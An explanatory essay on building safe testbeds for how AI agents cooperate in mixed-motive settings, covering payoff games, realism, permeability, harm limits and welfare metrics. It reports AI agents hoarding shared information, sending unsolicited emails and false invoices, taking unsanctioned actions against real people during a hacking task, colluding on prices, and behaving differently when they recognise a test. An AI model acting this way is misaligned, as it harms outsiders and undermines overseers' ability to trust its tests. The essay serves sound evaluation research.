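# Real-world domains for safely testing how advanced AI agents cooperate

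## What a mixed-motive test is and what it needs

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal with some independence, choosing steps, carrying them out and adjusting to the results. The line between an ordinary AI system and an agent is unclear, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tends to reserve the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems. It uses "principal" for the person, group or organisation an agent acts for. If someone sends an agent to buy a used car and the dealer's own agent replies, the buyer and the dealer are both principals.

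A buyer and a dealer both want a sale but disagree about the price. This is a mixed-motive setting, meaning that the parties' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Hammond and colleagues say the vast majority of real strategic interactions are of this kind. If AI agents negotiate for the buyer and the dealer, and each does exactly what its principal wants, they will still disagree about the price and may lose the sale as a result. A mixed-motive test places AI agents in such a setting and records whether they achieve the gains available to them, by what means and at whose expense.

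In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) named and outlined the research programme behind these tests, drawing on decades of work on multi-agent systems. They wanted AI research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They distinguished this goal from alignment, which means making an agent's preferences match what its principal intends. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a human and the machine that serves them, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, among several principals whose preferences all count. They also specify that in environments where agents should learn to cooperate, cooperative skills must be crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable and measurable.

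### A dilemma in numbers

Cooperation is hardest in a social dilemma, a mixed-motive setting in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives climate change as an example, because each country contributes only a little to it and so has a reason not to cut its own emissions and to hope that others will cut theirs. The textbook case for two players is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to explain it to an audience of psychologists. The payoffs below, A's first, are the ones the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in a computer tournament, according to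 the Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B, whose payoffs are the same. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 each per round, which is still less than 3.

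Baumann separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the wish for the 2 extra points that come from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is the wish to avoid being the only one who cooperates, which loses the agent 1 point here. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both motives, while Chicken (two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve) contains only greed and Stag Hunt (two hunters can catch a stag only together) only fear. A tester who wants to know why an agent defects can therefore learn more from running all three games than from repeating one. Current models defected throughout the one-shot dilemmas in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), though contracts and mediators restored most of the cooperation.

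Mixed-motive situations lie between pure common interest and pure conflict. Parties have a pure common interest when whatever raises one party's payoff raises everyone's, as among teammates who care only about the team's score. In pure conflict, such as chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss. A tester can learn little about trust, deception or commitment from either extreme. Teammates have no reason to lie to one another or break a promise, so one agent can announce a plan and the rest can follow it. Chess opponents have no joint gain for a promise to protect, and each does better to ignore any message the other wants them to hear. Poker players do bluff, but a bluff betrays no trust because nobody at the table had a reason to rely on the bluffer.

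Pure conflict is also rare. There are 144 different games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Machine learning's best-known successes have nonetheless been in chess, Go and poker. In a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues found that work on pure conflict received 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers, compared with 2% in economics.

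### Four cooperative capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues group what cooperation requires under four cooperative capabilities and illustrate each with self-driving cars.

- **Understanding** means taking into account what one's actions will lead to, how others will behave, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. A car needs it to recognise that another driver is urgently trying to cross several lanes of fast traffic.
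- **Communication** requires some shared vocabulary, and once interests diverge it also requires a reason to believe what one hears. A car idling in a narrow car park may have to tell the others that it is waiting for someone up ahead to pull out.
- **Commitment** is the ability to make a credible promise or threat. Car A wants to cross several lanes in busy traffic, and car B will open a gap only if A commits to moving along and not staying in B's lane.
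- **Institutions** are the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape what everyone does. A congestion charge that AI helps to set, so that a whole population of drivers loses less time, would be one.

The worked dilemma tests these very unevenly. Both players already know all the payoffs, so better understanding changes nothing, and A earns more by defecting whatever B announces. A conditional commitment solves the dilemma: if B can bind itself to cooperate if and only if A does, A earns 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. An agent could handle that perfectly and still misread a police officer's wave, so to test understanding or communication, a designer needs situations where the parties have private information or must settle on one of several good outcomes.

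### Able to cooperate, and inclined to

A capability is something an agent can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay by Cecilia Elena Tilli, uses deception as the example, since an agent may be very good at deceiving but rarely do it.

The gap can be wide for cooperation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran groups of ten agents, all copies of the same language model, for twenty rounds. The agents earned revenue by completing tasks. Each task required four of the hundred pieces of information scattered across the group. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system. This is not a social dilemma, because no agent gains by refusing to share, so the refusals that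 occurred are more striking.

To find out why some groups did badly, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, completed 94.9% as many tasks as perfect players would have, so it evidently knew how to ask for what it needed and hand in the work. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, the figure fell to 15.2%. In its private notes, o3 wrote that one piece "will be a great bargaining chip", although agents had nothing to bargain over in this environment. When the experimenters then restored the normal rules and gave agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they shared, output nearly tripled.

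The bonus is the best evidence here that o3 could share but did not, because it changed the incentive to share without changing the task. The 15.2% is weaker evidence than it looks. A sister model, o3-mini, had a response rate of 94.6% when its peers made the requests, but its group reached only 17.2% of perfect play when software made them. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it, which would be a failure of competence. Tilli also warns of the opposite mistake, in which a tester sees that an agent exploits no one and concludes that it is disposed to cooperate, when it may just be bad at strategy.

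### Why testing one agent is not enough

Developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, and Hammond and colleagues built a small driving experiment to show what this can miss. They trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. The two trained models together failed in 31 of 40, although each was correct by its own rules and their interests did not conflict.

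Groups can also develop biases that their members lack. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeatedly paired 24 language-model agents at random. Each agent in a pair named a letter from a list of ten, and both gained if the letters matched and lost if they did not. Every agent remembered its last five encounters. The groups soon agreed on a single letter. With an empty memory, agents running on two of the four models showed no significant preference among the ten letters, but their groups settled on certain letters far more often than on others. The bias came from how the agents reacted to experience. In a version with only two letters, M and Q, an agent that had just failed twice picked M 85% of the time, but when the two letters were swapped in its history, it picked Q only 45% of the time.

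De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put a similar effect into a formula. They showed an agent the current opinions of everyone else in its group and asked which of two opinions it supported. Let m run from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to +1, when everyone holds the first. The chance that the agent picks the first is then close to

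P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where β is the pull of the majority and h is the model's own leaning. Take β = 2 and h = 0.2 as an illustration. In an evenly split group the agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If 95% of the group already holds the second, the chance drops to about 6%, and the group stays where it is, against the leaning of every member. For one of the nine models in the study, Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of about a hundred opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck like this. Other pairs never did: groups that began heavily in favour of fossil fuels always drifted back to renewable energy.

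"Misalignment" in this study means only that a group holds the opinion opposite to the one it would reach from an even start, which is not the same as doing harm. The results also support single-agent testing more than the title suggests, since the formula, fitted to individual answers, correctly predicted which groups would get stuck. But each of those answers came from an agent that was looking at a group. An agent tested alone has no majority to follow, so β does not affect its behaviour. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) therefore suggests that platforms audit agents as groups, for instance where several agents together could get round a safety filter that stops each one individually.

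### What a table of payoffs leaves out

A domain is the kind of activity in which agents are tested, such as trade, bargaining or driving. A testbed is a particular environment built or set aside for testing, with its own rules, participants and measurements. The payoff table above is a minimal testbed.

It leaves out long horizons, which can reverse the result. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that B cooperates until A defects and never again. If A always cooperates, its expected total is 3/(1 − δ) points. If A defects from the start, it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The two totals are equal at δ = ½, so with the same payoffs, a purely selfish agent should defect in a single encounter but cooperate when another round is more likely than not. This requires B to remember A's defection, since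 otherwise B cannot punish it.

The table also leaves out tools. A player in it has two moves, while a working agent might look up the other side's record, draft a contract, write to a third party or alter a shared file, and nobody has labelled those actions "cooperate" or "defect" in advance. The principals are missing as well. The table gives A's interests as numbers that everyone can read, but a real buyer may not know how much more they would pay to avoid another week of searching, so the buyer's agent has to find out or guess. The dealer's agent, meanwhile, has good reason to misstate what the dealer would accept.

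Tilli adds some difficulties peculiar to language models. The classic games are famous, so models were probably trained on text about them and may reproduce it. Small changes in a game's wording can shift behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. A model may also recognise an artificial scenario as a test and behave differently because of it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. But richer scenarios make it harder to tell a cooperative agent from one that merely reasons well. Tilli would rather measure single properties across many small tasks, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment even at a loss to itself, and then use whole scenarios to check the predictions from those measurements. That seems right, but a poorly designed scenario would make the check unreliable.

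Simulated societies restore part of what is missing. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), for example, agents with overlapping goals deal with one another in ordinary language. But a simulated buyer loses no real money in a bad bargain. Testing how agents behave when a bad bargain has real consequences requires real stakes, meaning outcomes that people carry out afterwards, such as payments or deliveries. An agent that can send real messages can send a damaging one to a stranger, and a car on a public road can endanger drivers who never agreed to take part. Limits on what agents may do during a test reduce this danger but don't remove it. The settings that reveal most about how agents cooperate are therefore those where their mistakes can affect real people, so test designers have to work out how much realism their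 question requires.

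## Setting the requirements: realism, repeatability and limits on harm

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, lists five requirements for environments in which many AI agents act for different principals. The environments should be scalable, high-fidelity, externally valid, safe and secure, and reproducible. These requirements can conflict. A bigger population costs more, so the tester may have to fill it with cheaper, less realistic agents. A live website is more realistic than a copy, but it changes between runs, which makes results harder to reproduce. A designer has to decide early which requirements the research question depends on.

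### Scale against fidelity

A scalable testbed can hold a realistic number of agents with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge. Two agents are enough for the sale of one car, but not for a marketplace with thousands of sellers. The direct check is to run the same test at several sizes and see whether the result changes. That is expensive, and Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, offer a way to predict part of the answer beforehand. They write the effect of a social mechanism, such as gossip about cheats, in a population of N agents as

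E(N) = Σⱼ qⱼ(N) Δⱼ(N) + interactions,

where qⱼ is the share of decisions that information reaches by route j, and Δⱼ is how much it changes a decision when it does. A tester can often read q from the program and measure Δ one decision at a time.

In one of the rule-based simulations, each agent that was cheated told four randomly chosen others. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions that relevant gossip reached fell from 0.75 to 0.013, and punishment almost disappeared, even though agents reacted to gossip as before. When a public record replaced private gossip, the share stayed near 0.93 and punishment continued. Language-model agents showed a similar drop. Gossip led to ten punishments in a group of 8 but reached none of the 945 decisions in a group of 64. Success in a group of 8 is therefore weak evidence that gossip would keep agents honest in a market of 64.

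A high-fidelity testbed captures how frontier agents, the most capable ones available, behave. Running thousands of them is expensive, so the foundation suggests using distilled models instead, which are small models trained to imitate the outputs of a large one. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) used distillation to simulate opinions spreading through a billion agents, with a small neural network making most of the decisions.

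The imitator that predicts the most individual decisions correctly may not be the one that best predicts the group total. Suppose 30 of 100 agents change their minds, and two imitators each get 90 of the 100 right. One makes five mistakes in each direction and still predicts 30 changes, while the other misses ten changes and predicts only 20. Guan and colleagues found that the version of their network with the best individual score (0.843 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was off by 7.1 percentage points on the share of agents changing their minds. A later version scored slightly lower, at 0.835, but was off by only 2.5 points. They recommend shortlisting imitators by individual accuracy and then picking the one whose group totals best match the original's.

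Using an ordinary small model without this training is riskier, because more capable models do not reliably cooperate better. In the information-sharing experiment by Yadav and colleagues, groups of o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect players would have, while groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varied 48-fold between models, and that the company that made a model explained more of the variation than its size did. Choosing a small model from the same company still does not ensure similar cooperation, since o3 and o3-mini are both OpenAI's. It is safer to run the large model and its stand-in through the same small games and compare the groups' results before scaling up.

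A model that imitates behaviour well can still make a simulated population too uniform. *GenWorld* (2026), a city simulation that uses distillation to run more than 200,000 agents, warns that sharing one model's decision rule among many agents can reduce the differences between them. This matters in a mixed-motive setting, where a single persistent cheat may change how everyone else behaves.

Fidelity also depends on the setup around the model, including how much history it sees. In one social dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with a history length of 1 and 25% with a history length of 80, when the researchers had it answer without reasoning first. Google's Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated at every length. A test that gives an agent a shorter memory than it will have in use may therefore not show how it will behave.

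Simulated people need the same scrutiny. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested one agent on 375 customer-service tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The simulated customers' most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This barely affected the score, but it saved the agent about one tool call on average in successful conversations. In a bargaining test, a simulated buyer who starts by announcing what they would pay spares the agent the work of finding out, and the result won't show it. Jain and Sandhu suggest deciding how much fidelity is needed, then buying the cheapest simulator that provides it. In their tests, the cheapest one that followed all its instructions in at least 84% of conversations cost about 1.75 cents per conversation.

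### Repeatability and validity

The foundation wants testbeds to be reproducible so that researchers can compare methods. The simplest checks are to repeat a run on another day and to have another team repeat it from the written instructions. Commercial models can fail even the first check. When Wu and Xiao asked a model to share money with a partner it knew nothing about, the rate of giving rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name had not changed. The direction of their main comparison was steadier, since agents kept giving less to a partner who had reportedly kept the money in the past. A tester should record the exact model and date, and trust differences between conditions more than absolute levels.

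Repeatability is the requirement hardest to reconcile with realism. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The run took ten days and cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Such a run is too slow and expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Later runs would also take place under different conditions, because the internet changes and agents may find published accounts of the test online.

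Repeating a test takes even more resources when the agents interact. Experimenters usually assume that each participant's result depends only on that participant's own treatment, a condition the economist John List sets out in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026). If a tester gives half the agents in a market a better model, the other half's results change too, because they trade with the improved agents. The tester then has to compare whole markets, so a market of fifty agents counts as one observation instead of fifty.

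Near-perfect repeatability can also be a sign of low fidelity. When Guan and colleagues ran their billion-agent simulation five times with only the small network, the shares of opinions varied by less than 0.01%, but a network that imitated badly would have been just as consistent. When a live language model made half the decisions in a population of a million, the variation rose to as much as 0.34%.

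External validity, as the foundation uses the term, requires a principled account of when a test's conclusions should and should not be trusted. A tester has to name the intended conditions in advance and compare some predictions with what happens there. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared 9,115 runs of twelve models with human behaviour and, by a strict standard, classed none of its findings as transferable. That result counts against using agents as stand-ins for people, but counts less against tests of agents that will deal with other agents, which need not act like humans. Tests on real customers have limits too, since, as List points out, an experiment on a retailer's customers in Atlanta in 2026 does not settle what customers in Phoenix will do in 2030. The conditions that make a result more applicable, such as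 live counterparts and working tools, are also hard to hold constant and contain.

### Permeability

A safe and secure testbed lets researchers study dangerous group behaviour without releasing it. Testers can check this by listing every channel through which an agent could act, including payments, messages and shared files, and trying to send something harmless through each. This measures the testbed's permeability, a term that *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses for the extent to which events inside an agent economy and events outside it can influence each other.

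They also distinguish intentional agent economies, which somebody builds for a purpose such as safe experimentation, from spontaneous ones, which arise as people adopt agents. They expect a vast, spontaneous and highly permeable economy to emerge by default. No single actor will control its permeability, because it will result from the choices of everyone who connects an agent to something. The builder of a testbed can leave a connection out, so a test is one of the few places where one party can still limit permeability.

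Tomašev and colleagues argue that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. Even a special currency for agents must at some point buy computing power or something else that people want. But opening the economy brings the risk of contagion. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a crash among AI agents could spread like the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading. Opening the economy also turns exploitation that would otherwise be contained into real fraud.

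The argument holds for economies but not for tests. People want goods and services from an economy, but a test only has to produce knowledge, and researchers can take that knowledge out of a sealed testbed without letting the agents act outside it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents for high-risk sectors may need testing in an impermeable sandbox first. Testers can also control what enters the testbed separately from what leaves it. For example, trading agents could receive live prices while the software blocks every order they send. They would face real price changes at no risk to the market, but their own orders would never move the price, so the test could not show whether they might cause a crash.

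### Degrees of realism

In its most abstract form, a test of agents that buy and sell second-hand bicycles is a game with a table of payoffs. The tester can change one payoff at a time, repeat the game thousands of times and learn which incentive made an agent defect. The test can do almost no harm, but success shows only that an agent can handle a problem somebody else has already reduced to numbers.

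A simulated world includes some of the detail that a payoff table leaves out, so agents can, for example, lie about the condition of a bicycle's brakes. The harm stays small as long as the agents' tools are simulated too. An email function that writes to a file is safe, but one that sends real emails can affect people outside the simulation.

Building the simulation on real data replaces some of the designer's guesses about what different people want. *GenWorld* places its agents in the buildings of a real city and checks their demographics against the census, and Guan and colleagues drew their agents' profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Such data makes the mix of people more realistic, but it may also expose private information or carry the survey's biases into the results. Guan and colleagues advise treating such results as hypotheses to check. *From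 Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts economic simulations into six levels, from worlds with fixed rules to simulations that researchers keep aligned with real observations, and finds that most work remains at the lower levels.

In a closed trial with real stakes, recruited participants let agents trade their bicycles for them, then hand the bicycles over. The participants have their own preferences, not ones written by a designer, and can complain afterwards that their agent sold too cheaply. They can also lose money, property or privacy, but they have agreed to take part. A limited public deployment lets the agents deal with strangers on an ordinary website. It can show how people who have not volunteered for a study treat an agent, and how the agent copes with unplanned fraud and confusion, but those people then bear part of the risk.

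List has worked out what each of these changes contributes in experiments on people. The gap between a laboratory result and the effect in the market under study is

τ_lab − τ° = Δ_S + Δ_E + Δ_A + Δ_P.

Δ_S comes from studying the wrong people, Δ_E from an artificial environment, Δ_A from participants' awareness of being studied, and Δ_P from only some people agreeing to join. Recruiting real bicycle sellers removes Δ_S, and letting them trade real bicycles removes Δ_E. Δ_A and Δ_P disappear only when people do not know that a study is taking place, which means they cannot consent to it.

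With AI agents, a tester can also tell the people involved everything and the agent nothing. That would address evaluation awareness without deceiving any human. Kapoor and colleagues considered hiding their test from the agent but decided to disclose it, because capable models increasingly recognise tests anyway. They also reasoned that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test. This reasoning does not apply to tests of propensities, since an agent may keep its promises only because it believes someone is watching.

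List argues that the different kinds of experiment complement each other, and the same is true of tests of agents. If agents in a closed trial fail to agree on prices, the tester may not be able to tell from the trial alone whether they misunderstood their principals or bargained too hard. The tester can then return to a simulation, hold the principals' preferences fixed and see whether the agents still fail to agree.

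### Working out the largest possible loss

Before running a test, a designer can ask how much damage the agents could do if they all behaved as badly as their permissions allow. This worst case is a cruder measure than expected harm, but estimating it doesn't require predicting how the agents will behave.

| | Simulation | 50 agents with $100 each | Agents with open network access |
|---|---|---|---|
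| **Largest direct loss** | None beyond running costs | $5,000 | No calculable limit |
| **Can the tester undo it?** | Yes, by restarting | Mostly, by refunds and returns | Often not |
| **Can outsiders lose?** | No | No, if all trades stay inside the group | Yes |

The middle figure, 50 × $100 = $5,000, holds only if the money is prepaid and the agents cannot borrow, promise later payments or reach anyone's other accounts. Any belongings that participants offer also count, so $60 of goods each would raise the limit to 50 × ($100 + $60) = $8,000. Repeating the $5,000 trial in ten separate markets, to get ten observations instead of one, puts up to $50,000 at stake.

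Most mistakes would cost the group far less than the limit. If an agent overpays by $40, its principal loses $40 and the seller gains it, so the group as a whole loses nothing. The principal still has a grievance, so a designer needs to limit each person's loss as well as the total. If the organiser supplies the $100, participants risk none of their own money, but they may take less care over their instructions to their agents.

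No such sum exists for the agents with network access, even if their budget is zero, because the loss depends on how many people they reach, what they send and what those people do next. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents in AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Those emails might only have wasted some time, but an agent with the same access could also publish a private address or damage someone's files. The designer has no figure to put in the table for either.

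A trial with more money at risk can even be safer than one with less. A trial that could misdirect $5,000 among volunteers, but holds every payment for a week before it becomes final, may be safer than one with a $50 limit in which an agent can reveal a participant's medical history, because the organiser can return the money but cannot undo the disclosure. Similarly, a stranger losing $20 to a test agent may be worse than a volunteer losing $100, because only the volunteer agreed to the risk.

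European law also treats reversibility as a safeguard. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 60*, companies that test high-risk AI systems in real conditions need an approved plan and normally have at most six months, which they can extend by another six. The European Commission's *Recital 141* calls for safeguards so that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. According to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, participants may withdraw at any time without giving a reason, but withdrawal does not affect what the testers have already done. Many trading trials would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, though their designers could still borrow its conditions. The right to withdraw would still be of little use to people who are affected by a test without taking part, because the Act defines a test's subjects as its participants.

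### Must realism and risk rise together?

Realism has several components, so getting better evidence does not always require giving up safety, although the five degrees of realism suggest that it does. *Field experiments* (Harrison and List, 2004) separates six components for experiments on people: the participants, the information they bring, the goods they handle, the rules, the stakes and the environment. A designer can make some of these real and keep others artificial.

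A test can use real preferences and goods without large stakes. In Anthropic's Project Deal, AI agents traded employees' own belongings, so the preferences were real although the sums were small. Small sums probably reduce realism less with AI agents than with people, because a language model has no money of its own and the stake appears mostly as a number in its instructions, which a tester can easily change. It is harder to reproduce how people instruct their agents when stakes are high, since someone selling a house will brief an agent more carefully than someone selling a lamp.

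An artificial task can also be dangerous. In July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while working on an artificial hacking puzzle set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The danger came from the internet access AISI had deliberately given them and did not depend on the puzzle being more realistic.

For some questions, though, a realistic test requires the exposure. Testing how an agent treats strangers requires people who are not expecting it, and testing whether agents can disturb a market requires a market they can disturb. Designers can still reduce the exposure, for example by recruiting people who agree that an agent may contact them at some point in the next month, without telling them when or about what. These people would know about the study, so some of List's Δ_A would remain, and volunteers may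 differ from the public. But everyone the agent was supposed to contact would have agreed to it, and an outgoing filter that allows only their addresses would prevent the agent from emailing anyone else.

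## Choosing what to measure, and telling cooperation from collusion

After deciding how realistic a test should be and whom it may expose to harm, a designer must decide what counts as a good result. Obvious scores, such as profit or the number of deals, cover only the parties to a deal. They therefore cannot distinguish cooperation from collusion, in which some parties cooperate in a way that harms others or breaks the rules that bind them. For example, three shops that agree to double their prices are cooperating with one another at their customers' expense.

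### What the parties gain

Suppose a seller would accept no less than $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay no more than $100. A sale creates a surplus of $40, the total gain over having no deal. At a price of $62, the seller gains $2 and the buyer $38. Write uᵢ for the gain of party i, n for the number of parties, S for the sum of their gains and S* for the largest sum that any available deal could have produced. The share of the possible surplus that the agents achieved is then

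E = S / S*.

E is 100% at any price from $60 to $100, because the price only moves money from one side to the other. E falls when the agents overlook something worth trading. If the seller also has a lock that is worth $5 to the seller and $20 to the buyer, the largest possible surplus is $55, and agents who sell the bicycle without the lock achieve 40/55, or 73%. To calculate E, a tester has to know what each item is worth to each side. In a trial with people's own belongings, the owners may be unsure or exaggerate.

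E leaves out who received the gains. Each party's share is

sᵢ = uᵢ / S,

which at $62 is 5% for the seller. A low share has several possible causes: the seller's agent may bargain badly, or it may have started in a weak position. Running the sale again with the two agents on opposite sides helps to tell these apart. Shares become hard to interpret once somebody loses. At $110 the seller gains $50 and the buyer is $10 worse off than with no deal, so their shares are 125% and −25%.

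For larger groups, a single number can summarise how unequal the gains are. The Gini coefficient compares every pair of parties:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2nS).

G is 0 when everyone gains the same. When the bicycle sells for $62, G is 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two parties. But G ignores the size of the gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 0 whether both players cooperate or both defect, although mutual cooperation gives each player three times as much. The geometric mean of the gains, a form of what economists call Nash welfare, depends on both the size of the gains and how they are divided. For the bicycle, it is √(2 × 38), or about 8.7, at $62 and 20 at $80. It is zero if either party gains nothing.

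The rate of agreement is the number of deals divided by the number of cases in which a deal could have benefited everyone involved. It doesn't measure how good the deals are, and an agent that accepts every offer will score well. The tester should therefore include cases where agents should refuse a deal, such as when a seller needs $100 and a buyer can pay only $80, and separately report how often agents agree in those cases.

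Rule-breaking should also be measured per opportunity, since an agent that writes to forty suppliers has more chances to lie than one that writes to two. Deciding what counts as a breach is harder. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run real and simulated businesses, gives a usable standard in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Models often misremember prices, so the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window (the text it can draw on at that moment) or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This count still gives a small fib the same weight as a large fraud, and it omits harm that breaks no rule.

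### What happens to everyone else

For people outside the deal, the corresponding sum is

X = Σₖ (vₖ − vₖ⁰),

where vₖ is how well off outsider k ends up and vₖ⁰ is how well off they would have been without the deal. Nobody can observe vₖ⁰ directly. The tester has to estimate it, for example from a second run in which the agents had no way of making the deal.

Measuring only money can understate agents' effect on outsiders. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything. Muse was idle for more than 40 hours at a stretch, while Qwen 3.8 sent strangers over $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done. The two models tie on both revenue and money taken from outsiders, because nobody paid the invoices and Bottleneck Labs voided them immediately. To distinguish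 them, a tester has to count attempts to take money as well as actual losses, along with unwanted contact such as the 2,797 spam emails the agents sent in total.

### Three sellers and a hundred buyers

A tester who adds figures together can miss a harm, even if the figures are complete. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit for a good, and 100 buyers each want one unit and value it at 20. The sellers set prices in whole numbers, and the buyers divide evenly among the cheapest sellers. If the sellers compete, the price settles at 11, since cutting it to 10 would leave no profit. They could instead reach an understanding to charge 18.

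| | Price of 11 | Price of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sellers' total gain** | 100 | 800 |
| **Buyers' total gain** | 900 | 200 |
| **Total surplus** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Achieved surplus, E** | 100% | 100% |
| **Inequality among sellers, G** | 0 | 0 |
| **Buyers' gain compared with a price of 11** | 0 | −700 |

Scores based on total surplus and on harmony among the sellers, who split the sales evenly and never quarrel, are the same in both columns. Adding the buyers' loss of 700 to the sellers' extra profit of 700 gives zero, so the harm appears only if the tester reports the effect on buyers separately. The tester has to define insiders as the parties to the sellers' understanding, which makes the buyers outsiders even though they take part in each sale.

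In most markets some buyers drop out as the price rises, so total surplus reflects part of the harm. Suppose 30 of the 100 buyers value the good at only 15. At a price of 11, everyone buys and the total surplus is 850. At 18, those 30 buy nothing and it falls by 150, to 700. But the buyers' gain falls by 610, from 750 to 140, so the drop in total surplus is only about a quarter of their loss.

Economists who study pricing programs often use a measure that looks at profit directly. It places the sellers' profit π on a scale from the competitive level to the level a single owner of all three shops could reach:

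K = (π − π_competition) / (π_monopoly − π_competition).

In the original example, a single owner could charge 20 and earn 1,000, so K at a price of 18 is (800 − 100)/(1,000 − 100), or 0.78. To calculate K, the tester needs to know the competitive price. That is easy in a designed game and much harder in a real market, where costs are private and change from week to week.

The price of 18 can last without any communication, for the same reason that selfish players can cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. At 18 each seller earns about 267 a round. A seller who cuts to 17 wins all 100 buyers and earns 700 once, but if the others respond by returning to 11 for good, it earns only about 33 in each later round. With δ again the chance of another round, keeping to 18 pays if

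267/(1 − δ) ≥ 700 + 33δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 0.65. With eight sellers the threshold rises to 0.87, because each one gives up a smaller slice of the 800 by breaking ranks. The sellers only need to see one another's prices.

### Collusion with and without a private channel

Anthropic ran a game of this type in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Between three and eight AI agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third the group had explicitly agreed on price floors. When the researchers removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic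 also calls collusion.

The evidence of collusion is much stronger for the version with the channel, because testers can read the agreement. Matching prices do not prove collusion, since sellers competing fiercely also charge the same price, as all three do in the worked example when they charge 11. Testers need to know how far the common price is above the competitive one, which Anthropic does not report for the version without the channel. Anthropic also found that copies of a model in the same situation tend to make the same choices, so some of the matching might have occurred even if the agents had never looked at the board. A tester could check this by hiding the board in some runs and mixing models from different developers in others.

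*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports elevated prices as well as matching ones. Seller agents could drift into tacit collusion, meaning collusion without an explicit agreement, even when they had no channel for coordinating. Telling them not to collude was often insufficient while collusion was profitable and nothing in the environment enforced the rule. The researchers fixed an indicator for each risk in advance and calculated it from outside the simulation. This is a sensible precaution when there may be no incriminating message to find, because the results do not depend on the agents' own accounts.

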